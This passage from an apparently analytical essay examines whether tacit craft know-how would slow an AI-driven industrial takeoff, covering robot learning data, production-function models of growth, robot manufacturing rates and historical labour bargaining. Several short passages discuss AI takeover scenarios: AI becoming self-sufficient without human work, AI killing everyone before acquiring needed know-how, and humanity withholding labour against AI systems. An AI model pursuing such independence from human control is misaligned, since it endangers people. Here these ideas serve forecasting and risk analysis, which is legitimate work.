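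openness = (d − d_closed) / (d_open − d_closed),

kept between 0 and 1. If closed means 1 cm and open means 11 cm, a hand with its thumb and finger 6 cm apart is half open. It is half open whether it is resting on a block of foam or gripping a steel bar as hard as it can. The camera doesn't record force, so a robot trained on these numbers can learn where a fitter's hands went but not how hard they pushed.

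Human video still helps robots learn. Ma and colleagues' robots, trained on 14,600 hours of robot recordings alone, succeeded in 20.0% of attempts at 20 real tasks for which they had no specific training. Adding 45,900 hours of human video raised this to 30.5%. The benefit was much larger in a separate test, where the researchers changed the tablecloth and lighting after the robots had practised four tasks. Robots whose model had first trained on human video succeeded 67.5% of the time, against 2.5% for the others.

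However, each further gain takes more video. In simulated tests of models trained on between 100 and 50,000 hours of video, success rose by about the same amount each time the hours doubled, so going from 25,000 to 50,000 hours helped about as much as going from 100 to 200. Adding more kinds of tasks and scenes helped more than adding hours of the same kind.

Sensor gloves could supply the missing force data. In *Import AI 480*, Clark describes Tactus, a knitted glove from Meta that measures the force at each fingertip and tracks the hand even when an object hides it from the camera. The fingertips are only 1.5 mm thick, which matters because a fitter who can't feel the bolt won't work normally. A robot would need comparable sensors in its own fingers to make full use of the recordings.

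### Getting the know-how out of factories

Language models can instead recover some unspoken know-how as text. *Tacit Knowledge Extraction via Logic Augmented Generation and Active Inference* (Lamazzi, Gangemi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three videos of people repairing two phones and a games console. Working only from the narration, the models first identified between 57% and 81% of the tools. When asked what else must have been present for each step to be possible, every model identified more than 90%. In one case, the narrator said only to lay a bracket back on, and the model inferred that this takes tweezers, which the video shows the technician using.

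The cheapest commercial model, at about $5 per hour of video, was also the most accurate. But the models filled the gaps from general knowledge of repairs, which wouldn't reveal that one bolt in a particular pump unscrews the wrong way. Lamazzi and colleagues haven't yet tested whether workers can follow the resulting instructions.

They chose phone repairs because little video of factory assembly is public. Other factory data are hard to gather too. Some firms keep test results on paper or as scans of handwritten forms, and many machines store their readings where the team at the next machine can't see them. Chipmakers may refuse to let data leave the building because they fear leaks. Even when a firm agrees to share its data, someone who knows the equipment has to explain whether two identical columns come from one sensor or two.

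Andy suspects that the world's machine shops have an excellent training set on "dusty, oily hard drives", made up of drawings and the programs machinists used to cut the parts. To get it, an AI company would have to negotiate with the owners of thousands of shops, and some workers may object to being recorded. Both obstacles could shrink quickly if the data became valuable enough, because shops would then have a financial reason to find their old files.

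### Practising until it works

In reinforcement learning, a machine tries something, receives a score and adjusts itself to make high-scoring actions more likely. Unlike a machine that learns by imitation, it can become better than any person it has watched.

Practice takes the least human effort in simulation. In *Zetta-RSR*, simulated robots collected data unattended for five hours, though people had spent an unrecorded amount of time setting up the simulation. AI can now do some of this setup. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave language models four hours to train controllers for simulated robots. The better models trained a four-legged robot to stand up reasonably well, but none succeeded with a humanoid.

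A simulation contains only what its makers knew to include. The makers of a simulation of Fogbank production would have left out the impurity the material needed, because nobody knew it mattered, so no amount of practice there would have led an AI to discover it. Similarly, an AI that learned machining in *MillBill*'s simulator would never find out that thin brass vibrates.

Practice on real machines avoids this problem. Physical Intelligence, an American company that develops general-purpose robot models, used reinforcement learning on real tasks in 2025. The company claimed that its latest model could double a robot's output on tasks such as making espresso (The Robot Report, *Physical Intelligence raises $600M to advance robot foundation models*, 2025). People also don't need to watch every attempt closely. In *Zetta-RSR*, one operator supervised four robots, which made 600 recordings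 in six or seven hours.

Failed attempts are much more expensive in a factory than in software. Karvonen caused thousands of dollars of damage while learning to machine, lost employers tens of thousands more by working slowly, and estimates that a single mistake can cost hundreds of thousands. *Mulligan* (2026), which tested robots on tasks such as routing a cable, measured tasks finished per minute of robot time, so failed attempts counted as lost time.

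Suppose an AI needs 10,000 attempts to learn to pour a difficult casting, and each attempt occupies a furnace for a day. Learning would take 27 years with one furnace and 100 days with a hundred, but the foundry would still pay for thousands of bad castings. Running attempts in parallel also doesn't shorten the wait when a result takes years to appear. Karvonen gives the example of waterproofing, where a mistake may not show until rot appears several years later.

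A machine that chose its attempts well would need fewer of them. Current models are uneven at this. Princeton's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* reports that agents built on strong models available in March 2026 failed at hard block-building tasks, and suggests that the agents may have explored too little. But in *CAPEX* (2026), a method that helps a model use its past experience raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 2 in 20 to 12 in 20 when moving objects from a simulated kitchen counter to a cabinet. The cost of each success fell from $14.57 to $1.43. Engineers can use the successful attempts as demonstrations for a smaller, faster robot model, so AI may also take over part of the demonstrator's job.

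### What robots could do in late 2026

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a model from April that can combine skills it learned separately. Its developers asked a robot to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task they had never demonstrated. The robot did part of the job after a few failed attempts, and did much better when a person talked it through each step. The developers then trained a second model on those spoken instructions so that it could guide the robot in place of a person.

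The π0.7 model also folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although all its folding data came from other robots. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports an 80% success rate. This matched human operators who averaged 375 hours of experience steering robots but were using those arms for the first time. The operators worked by remote control, which is much harder than folding a shirt by hand.

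Robots are still slow at many simple jobs. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) tested π0.5, an older Physical Intelligence model, on tasks such as putting a marker in a mug and stacking three bowls. The model succeeded in 64 of 100 attempts, and its successful attempts typically took 35 seconds. A person needs only a few seconds. A modified version took about 27 seconds with a similar success rate.

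General language models can also control robots, but they react too slowly to direct every movement. Berman and colleagues estimate that a legged robot needs about 83 commands a second, while the models they tested could give only one every few seconds. Even when the simulation paused while the models computed, they completed at most 5.5% of tasks when they moved a robot arm directly. In *RoboHarness*, Qu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a description of the robot and had it write the control programs, so that code handled the fast movements.

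| Test | Training for these particular tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues: 20 real tasks | None | 30.5% success |
| π0.7: folding T-shirts on an unfamiliar robot | Folding data from other robots only | 80% success |
| Qu and colleagues: 100 simulated household tasks | None | Average score of 45.7% |
| Berman and colleagues: simulated kitchen tasks, moving the arm directly | None | 0–5.5% success |

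Most adults can do all of these tasks without training, so the results are weak evidence of whether robots could fit bearings or judge molten metal. But Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) shows a robot doing some metalwork. It removes the rough edges from metal spacers used in its own assembly, using a model that another firm had obtained after four days of work. A video doesn't establish how often the robot gets it right. A firm that uses Physical Intelligence's models to pack orders told the company that each new model had worked faster and more reliably, but the firm still employed remote staff to step in.

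### Making the craft unnecessary

If engineers can redesign a product so that making it no longer requires a craft, no machine has to learn that craft. A mechanical watch keeps good time only if someone makes and adjusts its balance spring carefully. In a quartz watch, a circuit counts the vibrations of a crystal, so even a cheap one keeps better time without that adjustment. The Swiss watch industry lost about two-thirds of its jobs in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because of quartz.

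Seiko began its quartz project in 1959 and took ten years to bring a quartz wristwatch to market. Switching to quartz also required new skills, such as cutting the crystals and making tiny circuits. Redesign can take expensive trial and error too. In the 1950s the British firm Pilkington learned to make flat glass by floating it on molten tin, which removed the need to grind and polish it. For about fourteen months, its first full-scale production line made glass that nobody could sell.

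Software can replace some of the judgement in a trade more quickly. *MillBill*'s own system uses standard workshop rules to choose the cutters and the order of operations, then calculates the cutter's path, simulates the result and corrects errors. Without a language model, it left 97.0% of the surface within a tenth of a millimetre, better than GPT-6 Astra did by writing its own programs. Adding a fairly small language model raised this to 97.4%. On its own, that model scored 7.9%, lower than the uncut metal would have scored.

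A fixture that holds every part in exactly the same place can also let a simple robot arm do a job that would otherwise take a careful eye. CUNY's *Silicon Valley sees America's factories as AI's next proving ground* (2026) reports that manufacturers generally prefer robots built for one task to general-purpose humanoids. But a fixture pays for itself only if the factory makes many identical parts. Repair and small-batch work, which employs many of the most skilled people, benefits least.

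AI could change that calculation by making engineering cheaper. A fixture that takes an engineer two weeks to design may not be worth making for 50 parts, but it might be if an AI could design it in an hour and a machine could cut it overnight. Redesign therefore seems to be the route that gains most directly from AI's strength in cognitive work. Redesign does much less for equipment already in use, since a plant full of old pumps needs people who can repair them until it replaces the pumps.

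### Waymo's long road

Driving is the clearest example of a physical skill that machines have learned to a high standard. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009. Within about two years, its cars had completed ten difficult 100-mile routes in California without a person intervening. But Waymo didn't open a driverless service to the general public until October 2020, in Phoenix.

Much of that decade went into rare events, such as a cyclist swerving around an open car door. By 2020 Waymo's cars had driven over 20 million miles on public roads and its software had driven about 15 billion in simulation. A person learns to drive in perhaps fifty hours. But when Waymo's own researchers examined nearly 57 million miles driven without a human driver up to January 2025, they found far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on similar roads.

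Waymo can copy its driving software to a new car at almost no cost, but its service spread slowly because the company had to buy and equip each car, map and test in each new city, and in some places wait for permits. In the first half of 2025, its cars drove roughly two million miles a week without a human driver, or about one in every 30,000 miles Americans drive.

A factory could in some ways move faster than Waymo did. A robot behind a fence endangers fewer bystanders than a car does, so its owner can accept more mistakes, and engineers now have much better AI than Waymo had in its early years. But driving is a single skill with a huge market, and a company can collect examples on any road. Most crafts lack these advantages. A foundry's method for pouring one alloy may be used in only one building, and few investors would spend ten years teaching it to a machine.

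### Does every skill need its own training?

The argument from tacit knowledge is much stronger if each craft requires a separate effort like Waymo's than if future AI can pick up a new craft from a few examples, as people do. A learner driver's fifty hours of practice show that a brain can learn this way, though the learner has already spent years moving about and watching traffic. Karvonen suggests that automated AI researchers might find methods that need far less data. The π0.7 model's attempt at the air fryer offers some support, because its developers found only two air fryer recordings from their own robots, and both showed a robot closing one.

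In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) doubts that automating AI research would quickly give machines craft skills. Reed thinks that AI becomes good at whatever it gets to practise, and that developers have had to create the practice one task at a time. Most writing about a job is commentary rather than a record of someone doing it, so learning from it is like learning chess from commentary without seeing the games. Even a learning method that made a hundred times better use of data couldn't help if the relevant data didn't exist.

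That last point is correct, but an apprentice also arrives with no data about a particular foundry and gets it by working there. An AI with cameras and a robot arm could do the same. Reed's argument shows that AI would have to enter factories before it could master their crafts, but not how long it would then take. Reed replies that researchers shut in a data centre couldn't develop a good method of learning on the job without varied real problems to test it on. But developers already get such problems from customers. Physical Intelligence's partners use its models in wheel loaders, kitchens and a dairy.

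Evidence from current robots favours Reed on the need for practice. Ma and colleagues' model succeeded in about 14% of attempts at a set of simulated tasks before it had trained on them, and in up to 93% afterwards. Physical Intelligence reports that its partners improve every task in much the same way, by recording demonstrations, training, testing and using the failures to decide what to record next. It also argues that construction, surgery and warehouse work would each take "an entire company" to automate. The company sells models meant to reduce that work, so it has a reason to stress how hard automation is without them. Investors seem to believe it can help, since it was in talks in October at a valuation of about $20 billion with no revenue yet (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*).

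Training robots separately for every skill need not take long, though. If industry relies on 10,000 distinct manual skills and each takes 64 hours of demonstrations, as the household-style tasks in *Zetta-RSR* did, the total would be 640,000 hours, or about a year's work for 320 people. Teams could teach all the skills at the same time, and operators could then copy each one to every robot.

Real crafts would take much more than that. The demonstrators would have to be skilled workers, who are scarce and have other work to do, and robots would need better hands and a sense of touch. Reliability would also be expensive, as it was for Waymo, because a robot that fits nine bearings out of ten correctly still needs a fitter nearby. But even if each skill took a hundred times as much labour as in the example, the total would be 32,000 person-years, which a large industry could pay for.

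Premise 4 is therefore true of robots in late 2026, but it is a weak guide to how long craft know-how will limit much better AI. An AI that learned more efficiently would need shorter demonstrations and spoil fewer parts. It would benefit least in crafts whose results take years to appear. If a furnace lining lasts eight years when installed well and five when installed badly, an AI that could learn from a single example would still have to wait five years for that example, unless someone had kept records of old linings.

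## What a scarce skill does to the speed of takeoff

Suppose machines learn nearly every skill that a steelworks needs, but not how to line its furnaces. How much this slows production depends on how easily more machinery can make up for the missing skill. Economists often describe such cases with a formula for two inputs:

Y = [½C^ρ + ½S^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is output, C is the amount of AI and machinery, and S is skilled know-how, measured by how many people or machines can apply it. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ), so a lower ρ means the inputs replace each other less easily. If C and S both start at 1, output also starts at 1.

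### A thousand times as many machines

The table shows what happens to output when C rises and S stays at 1.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output when C is 10 | Output when C is 1,000 | Ceiling on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | None |

At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 2 / (1/C + 1/S).

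As C grows, 1/C shrinks towards zero but 1/S stays at 1, so output stays below 2. Similarly, if a traveller has to walk half the distance of every journey, the journey will take at least half as long as walking all the way, however fast they drive the rest.

At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes √(C × S), which has no ceiling. Above 1, machines can do the job without the skill, though less efficiently. If S fell to zero, output would be a quarter of C at an elasticity of 2, but zero at 1 or below.

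Near a ceiling, extra machines add very little to output. With C at 1,000 and an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the machinery raises output by 0.05%, while doubling the skilled workforce almost doubles it. If each input earns what it contributes, the skilled workers' share of income rises from half to 99.9%. Investors would stop buying machines long before then, but a sharp rise in skilled workers' pay would suggest that the ceiling was close. Mokyr found no such rise across Britain during the Industrial Revolution.

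Equal weights of ½ keep the arithmetic simple but probably overstate the importance of craft know-how, since installation, maintenance and repair are only about 6% of the labour in physical production. If craft know-how has a weight of 1/20, the ceiling rises to 20 at an elasticity of 0.5 and to about 3.6 at 0.3.

The ceiling also rises in proportion to S, so Binder's claim that output can grow twentyfold while people still do one task in twenty depends on how quickly more people can learn that task.

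### Weak links in models of growth

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, applies the same kind of formula to a whole economy, with many tasks instead of two inputs. Machines do some of the tasks and people do the rest. With an elasticity below 1, growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve", and partial automation can't make growth explode. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, and growth settles at a steady rate. Workers still earn about two-thirds of income even when they have very few tasks left.

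Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, fitted a later model to American data. They call tasks "weak links" because the scarcest one limits output, and they set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3. Most estimates of how easily capital replaces labour fall between 0.3 and 0.7, which they treat as an upper limit for the elasticity between tasks. They also point out that a computer chip has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of business income that goes to computers has fallen since 2000, from about 4.3% to 3.0%. We should expect such a fall if computers are a poor substitute for everything else.

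Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work accounts for a third of the economy. If AI did all of it with infinite productivity and nothing else changed, output would rise by less than a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3, but would more than triple at 0.75.

They also simulate how growth might change as automation spreads. If AI continues the historical pattern in American business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as the computer industry's have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Income then becomes infinite by about 2060, unless people must always do some essential task. In the slower simulation, growth looks the same for 75 years whether or not machines eventually take over everything, so we might not be able to tell from decades of growth figures which future we were in.

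These simulations only weakly support the argument from tacit knowledge. The elasticities are for labour in general, and craft know-how could be easier or harder to replace. Jones and Tonetti also had to ask ChatGPT to estimate when machines took over each task. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the data would show only that machines have improved at least 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, instead of at least 3.6.

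Their examples of tasks that people may keep for decades are also mostly irrelevant to factories. They include caring for a confused dementia patient at night, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. An economy could be very short of kindergarten teachers and still build power stations quickly. Only one example, rewiring a renovated building, is a craft of the kind discussed here.

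Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model spreads new ideas across all tasks, whereas companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. This is a good objection where research can speed things up. If a shortage of workers who can line furnaces kept a hundred steelworks idle, the owners would pay heavily for a machine that could do the lining or a furnace that didn't need it. But they might still have to wait years to learn whether the new lining lasted. Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a kind of labour that investment can increase.

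Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) makes the related point that the elasticity stops mattering once no weak link is human labour. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical person at general labour by about 2030 and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. The 2030 date looks optimistic, given how often robots in late 2026 still fail at household tasks. But the reasoning doesn't depend on the date, and growth explodes in Jones and Tonetti's own model once machines can do every task.

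### From a ceiling to a delay

With one apprentice per master, a hundredfold increase in skilled people takes at least 46 years, because each apprentice has to start from the beginning. But if one machine learns to line furnaces, its owner can copy the software to every machine with a suitable body. S can then grow as fast as companies can build those machines.

In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, output is stuck at about 2 while S is 1 and C is 1,000. If machines learn the skill and S also reaches 1,000, output rises to 1,000. With a lower elasticity, output is lower until machines learn the skill, and the jump is larger when they do. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) illustrates this with scenarios in which full automation always raises output a hundredfold, but most of the growth comes later when tasks are harder to substitute for one another. The review considers slow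 automation one of the better arguments against explosive growth, but concludes that slow automation is unlikely to prevent it.

Jones (2026) likewise writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth can accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links, "which delays the large gains". The disagreement is then mostly about how long the delay lasts.

The delay is the time AI takes to learn the skill plus the time companies take to build the machines, minus any overlap. Suppose there are 10,000 suitable robots, industry needs a million, and the number of robots doubles every year. Building them takes about 6.6 years. If AI needs three years to learn the skill and nobody builds robots until it has, the total is 9.6 years. If companies build general-purpose robots in the meantime, learning the skill adds nothing to the 6.6 years. A skill that took eight years to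 learn would add only 1.4 years.

Companies are more likely to build robots before the robots have learned a scarce skill if they can earn money from other work in the meantime. A general-purpose robot can move boxes until it learns to line furnaces, whereas a machine designed only for lining furnaces would stand idle. General-purpose robots could therefore shorten the delay even if a specialised machine would eventually do the job better.

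A robot with different fingers may need more practice to use a copied skill, although π0.7's success at folding shirts with unfamiliar arms suggests that some skills carry over well. Copied software also wouldn't include facts specific to one site, such as which bolt on an old pump unscrews the wrong way, so robots would have to learn those at each plant.

### How fast could companies build the machines?

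Davidson and Hadshar note that developers can run millions of copies of a new AI system almost at once, while producing millions of humanoid robots would take years, even with a perfect design.

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production had been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. Production of robotic arms, an older and more useful product, was doubling only about every eight years.

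Denain and Rivière then ask what would happen if robots became able to do most manual work and demand surged at the end of 2027. A new robot factory would take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts would be high-precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's speed into enough force to move a limb. Existing suppliers make enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, if they sell to nobody else. Denain and Rivière think a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million is plausible.

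Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million robots a year would take between 40,000 and 120,000 factory workers. Most of the jobs wouldn't need advanced skills, and companies could train people while the factories were being built. If that is right, a shortage of craft knowledge wouldn't delay robot assembly much, though it might delay the suppliers who make the reducers. The estimate leaves out robots that help build robots, which would speed up production after the first few years.

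Davidson and Hadshar do include this feedback, and estimate that the number of robots could at first double in about a year. One of their methods starts from American manufacturing, which each year produces roughly half the value of its buildings and machines. If all that output were new buildings and machines, their total value would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut that to a year or less.

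Davidson and Hadshar's other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A robot that costs $100,000, works day and night and is twice as productive as an average labourer might do $240,000 worth of work a year, enough to pay for another robot in five months. But factories couldn't expand that fast without enormous extra cost, which lengthens the estimate to between one and two years. They then bring it back to about a year by assuming that AI replaces the expensive human thinking that goes into making robots. For the real world, they say only that they expect early doublings to take "a few years".

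Some researchers think later doublings could take only days or weeks, partly because fruit fly populations can double in days. Epoch AI considers such comparisons weak evidence. Fruit flies show that something with a brain can reproduce quickly, but they don't have to make furnaces, bearings and chips.

Binder gets a similar figure of about a year from tables of what industries buy from one another. The fuller calculation, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, finds that the economy would still double in just over two years if robots and computing cost ten times as much as expected and factories ran no harder than they do today. Construction delays slow growth but don't stop it. One reader objected that advanced chips might be the bottleneck because their supply chain is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that an economy designed for fast growth could build more of that supply chain in advance,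 but he hadn't yet studied chips in detail.

These estimates of yearly doubling leave out the time it takes to acquire know-how. Davidson and Hadshar's estimates start after AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies. Binder's assumes that developers have finished the research needed to create robotic workers. The tables record how much steel and electricity a foundry buys, but not what its workers know. The estimates are therefore useful for working out how much time would be available for AI to learn during construction. Binder expects the first doubling of total output to take several years, so a skill that takes two years to learn might cause little delay, while one that takes fifteen could cause a long delay.

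### A chip industry without its people

Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, calls AI self-sufficient if it could survive and grow with no human work. That would take robots, mines, power stations and chip plants as well as software. In January 2026 Cotra wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that this might happen within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, debating Cotra, gave a median of fifty years. Lee puts the chance that it happens within twenty years at less than 10%, and the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

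Lee's main reasons concern robots rather than know-how. A human hand has far better touch than a robot's, and a human body can work for decades, while a robot might need a new elbow motor after a week. Lee expects that, even with a good prototype, it would take 10 to 20 years to produce between 100 million and a billion cheap, reliable robots. Lee also remembers reporting on a company whose small delivery robots worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but its robots still weren't everywhere, and Lee couldn't say exactly why.

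Cotra thinks robots' control software holds them back more than their bodies do. Cotra also expects companies that make AI and its equipment to automate quickly, with AI in widespread use there no more than a couple of years after it can do the work. Another post in Planned Obsolescence predicts that once AI can do AI research better than people, it will produce systems that learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. The main remaining tasks would be installing AI in enough places and building enough robots. Cotra also allows that very intelligent AI might bypass ordinary robots by inventing tiny machines that copy themselves.

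Know-how could add to the delay. Lee gives the example of a chip industry that loses all its staff but keeps its machines and textbooks. Restarting the plants might take decades, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as which settings stop one machine from causing a particular problem. In the formula, S falls to zero, and if know-how is essential, output stays at zero until somebody recovers enough of it, however good the machines are.

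Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AI on the workers' know-how, because automating their jobs would be profitable. Cotra added that AI might also become good enough at learning to work out what was missing by reading the textbooks and improving through trial and error.

Lee doubted the first reply because a chip plant might not run much faster without its workers, in which case the owner would save only their wages. Cotra answered that the profit would come from opening more plants. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable, but wondered whether companies weren't opening them because Taiwanese expertise is hard to pass on. If so, that strengthens Cotra's case, because a company should be willing to pay more to record expertise when people who have it are harder to find. TSMC's need to send about a thousand people to Arizona gives it a reason to record what they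 know.

The profit motive is weaker further up the supply chain. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, asked who would bother to automate all the obscure suppliers that chipmaking depends on. A small firm that makes one kind of seal may have know-how that is essential to the whole industry but worth little to the firm. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle such work. They would need to learn quickly, because they may have had no training for that job.

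How quickly AI could relearn the work depends on how many of the problems can be solved at the same time. Suppose the industry had lost 10,000 machine settings, and finding each one took two weeks of tests. A single team would need almost 400 years, but a thousand teams could finish in 20 weeks if they could test every setting separately. In a chip plant, though, one fault often hides another, so engineers may have to fix them in sequence. Fixing 40 faults this way, with a three-month test run for each, would take ten years regardless of the number of engineers. More intelligent AI could find several faults in one run or guess the right settings sooner, but it couldn't shorten the three-month runs.

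Lee's example is therefore a good argument that machines and textbooks alone might not be enough. But it is a worst case for the speed of takeoff, because during a takeoff the people who run chip plants would still be there. AI could watch them, ask them questions and let them correct its mistakes for as long as they were willing to help. The example is closer to what would happen if AI killed everyone before learning what it needed, which is one reason Cotra is interested in self-sufficiency.

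### How Britain escaped its dependence on land

A bottleneck can also disappear without anyone supplying more of the scarce input. Until about 1600, wages in Britain rose only when the population fell, because fewer people then shared the same amount of land. Between 1750 and 1800 the population grew by about 45%. In medieval times that would have cut wages by more than a quarter, but they held roughly steady. Wages then grew more in sixty years than in the previous two hundred.

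Rents stayed almost flat as the population grew, though they should also have risen sharply if land had still been as important as before. The economists Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson fitted a growth model to centuries of such records and found that the economy's falling dependence on land explained much of its takeoff.

Coal was probably the main substitute, since its heat didn't require woodland. European cities near coalfields grew faster than others, but only after 1750. If S in the formula stands for land, Britain found ways to produce more without having to increase S much. AI could similarly reduce the need for a scarce craft by redesigning the product, as happened when watches switched to quartz.

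The British example also suggests that finding a substitute can take a long time. Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines by about 1712, but growth didn't accelerate sharply until around 1800. Using coal also created new demand for skilled engine builders and furnacemen.

Land may have been easier to replace than craft knowledge because it had fewer uses. Coal could heat a brewery, a brickworks and a house, so one substitute relieved the shortage in many places. If an AI designed a furnace that needed no lining, a steelworks could do without the furnace liner's skill, but it would still need someone who could repair its pumps.

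## How much bargaining power the holders of know-how have

A furnace liner whose work no machine can do has something to bargain with, but a scarce skill doesn't bring leverage by itself. The power to win concessions by withholding something depends on three conditions:

1. Withdrawing the skill must hurt the other side.
2. The people who hold it must be able to act together.
3. Replacing them must take longer than the other side can afford to wait.

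In the mill town, thirty fitters keep three hundred looms running. If they all stop work, the looms break down one by one over the following weeks, so an owner with a full warehouse might hardly notice at first. If only ten stop, the other twenty can keep two hundred looms going. If the next town has thirty unemployed fitters, the strike could be over in days, even though training a fitter takes years.

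Workers, firms, states and humanity as a whole could each have leverage, but they hold different things and would use them differently.

| Holder | What it can withhold | Who decides | How others could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in a trade | Their labour, and their help in teaching machines | A union, if there is one | Train or hire other people, or automate |
| A firm such as ASML | Machines, spare parts and repairs | Its managers | Recruit its staff and copy its products |
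| A state | Permission to export | Its government, often with allies | Build a domestic industry |
| Humanity, against AI systems | All human work | Nobody | Use robots, or people who won't join in |

An ASML engineer may know how to align a mirror, but ASML owns the drawings and spare parts, so it has more power to bargain with chipmakers than any single engineer. A government can overrule the company, as the Dutch government did by blocking exports to China. China has also banned the export of its technology for separating rare-earth metals, which go into the magnets of electric motors, since 2023.

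### The self-acting mule

Britain's cotton spinners met all three conditions in the 1820s. On the spinning mules of the time, a carriage with several hundred spindles rolled outwards under power, stretching and twisting the yarn. The spinner then pushed it back by hand while controlling how fast the spindles turned and where the yarn wound onto them. Doing this well took long practice. When a spinner stopped work, his machine stopped too, and so did the piecers, the assistants who mended broken threads. The spinners also had unions.

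After strikes around Manchester in 1824 and 1825, mill owners asked Richard Roberts, the maker of the planing machine, for a mule that would work without a skilled spinner. Roberts patented a first version in 1825 and a much better one, which controlled the winding automatically, in 1830. Andrew Ure, a chemist who wrote in praise of factories, expected this "self-acting" mule to restore order among the workers.

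The economic historian William Lazonick found that the spinners kept much of their position after the new machines arrived. The machines still needed adjusting and tending, and mill owners mostly gave that job to men, now called minders. The minder also recruited, paid and supervised his piecers, so the owner didn't have to manage them. Owners competed with one another, and few wanted a long fight over replacing the minders with cheaper workers. Later in the century the minders had some of the strongest unions in Britain, which negotiated detailed lists of piece rates. Spinners of the finest yarn went on using hand-operated mules for decades.

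Roberts's self-acting mule had removed much of the hand skill from spinning, so the minders' leverage can't have come mainly from that skill. It came from their organisation and their usefulness as supervisors. Leverage can therefore outlast the know-how that first produced it. But the minders' success did little for the piecers, who did much of the work for a fraction of the pay and often waited years for a mule of their own.

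### Moving the knowledge into the office

Employers can also try to learn what the workers know. The American engineer Frederick Taylor, who had trained as a machinist, knew that workers deliberately worked slowly and kept managers from learning how fast a job could be done. In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911) he urged managers to collect the workmen's traditional knowledge and reduce it to "rules, laws, and formulae".

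Taylor's experiments on cutting metal suggest how long it could take managers to acquire this know-how. The best speed for a lathe depends on twelve variables, including the hardness of the metal, the depth of the cut and the shape of the tool. Machinists judged all this from experience. Taylor and his colleagues worked on the problem on and off for 26 years and cut more than 800,000 pounds of steel and iron into chips. They produced slide rules that gave the right speed in under a minute. Managers could then set the speed from an office, though somebody still had to set up the lathe and notice when a casting had a hard spot.

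Workers could refuse to be studied. In 1911 an officer at the Watertown Arsenal, an army factory in Massachusetts, had a man with a stopwatch time one of the moulders, who made the moulds for castings. The moulders walked out, and Congress investigated. Their skill got them that hearing, but the result lasted because Congress passed a law that barred the army from paying for stopwatch studies from 1915 until 1949.

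In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble described a choice between two ways of automating machine tools. One was record-playback, which engineers at General Electric and elsewhere developed in the late 1940s. A machinist made one part by hand while the machine recorded its own movements on tape, and playing back the tape made copies. The other was numerical control, which the US Air Force paid to develop. Engineers worked out the movements from a drawing and wrote them as a program. Industry chose numerical control. Noble argued that managers and engineers liked it partly because it took control of the work away from machinists.

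Numerical control could also cut complicated aircraft parts that no machinist could shape by hand, so factories might have adopted it even if nobody had cared about control over the work. Noble has better evidence of what managers hoped for than of what they got. Early programs had mistakes and tools wore down, so factories still needed operators who could tell when a cut was going wrong.

Record-playback resembles imitation learning, but it left machinists with more bargaining power than imitation learning might, because a factory needed a machinist to record every new part. A robot model trained on thousands of recordings may be able to perform a task that nobody has demonstrated, as Physical Intelligence's robot partly did with the air fryer.

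Roberts's mule, Taylor's slide rules and China's lithography project all began because somebody who depended on other people's skill paid to end that dependence. Holders of know-how who use their leverage therefore tend to lose it sooner. Roberts took about five years to get his mule right, Taylor spent 26 years on his experiments, and Low and colleagues expect China to need until the late 2030s, so skilled people may still have leverage for much of a working life. But workers who hold back for fear of provoking automation gain little from their position, and high wages give an employer much the same reason to automate even if nobody strikes.

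### Hyundai's humanoid robots

Hyundai Motor, South Korea's largest carmaker, owns Boston Dynamics, maker of the humanoid robot Atlas. In January 2026, Hyundai's union declared that "not a single robot" could enter its workplaces without an agreement (The Korea Times, *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment*, 2026). South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, compared such resistance to that of the Luddites, the English workers who broke textile machines in the 1810s, and warned that "you cannot dodge a great cart that is rolling toward you" (The Korea Times, 2026). The head of the metalworkers' union disagreed, pointing out that South Korea already has the world's highest density of industrial robots.

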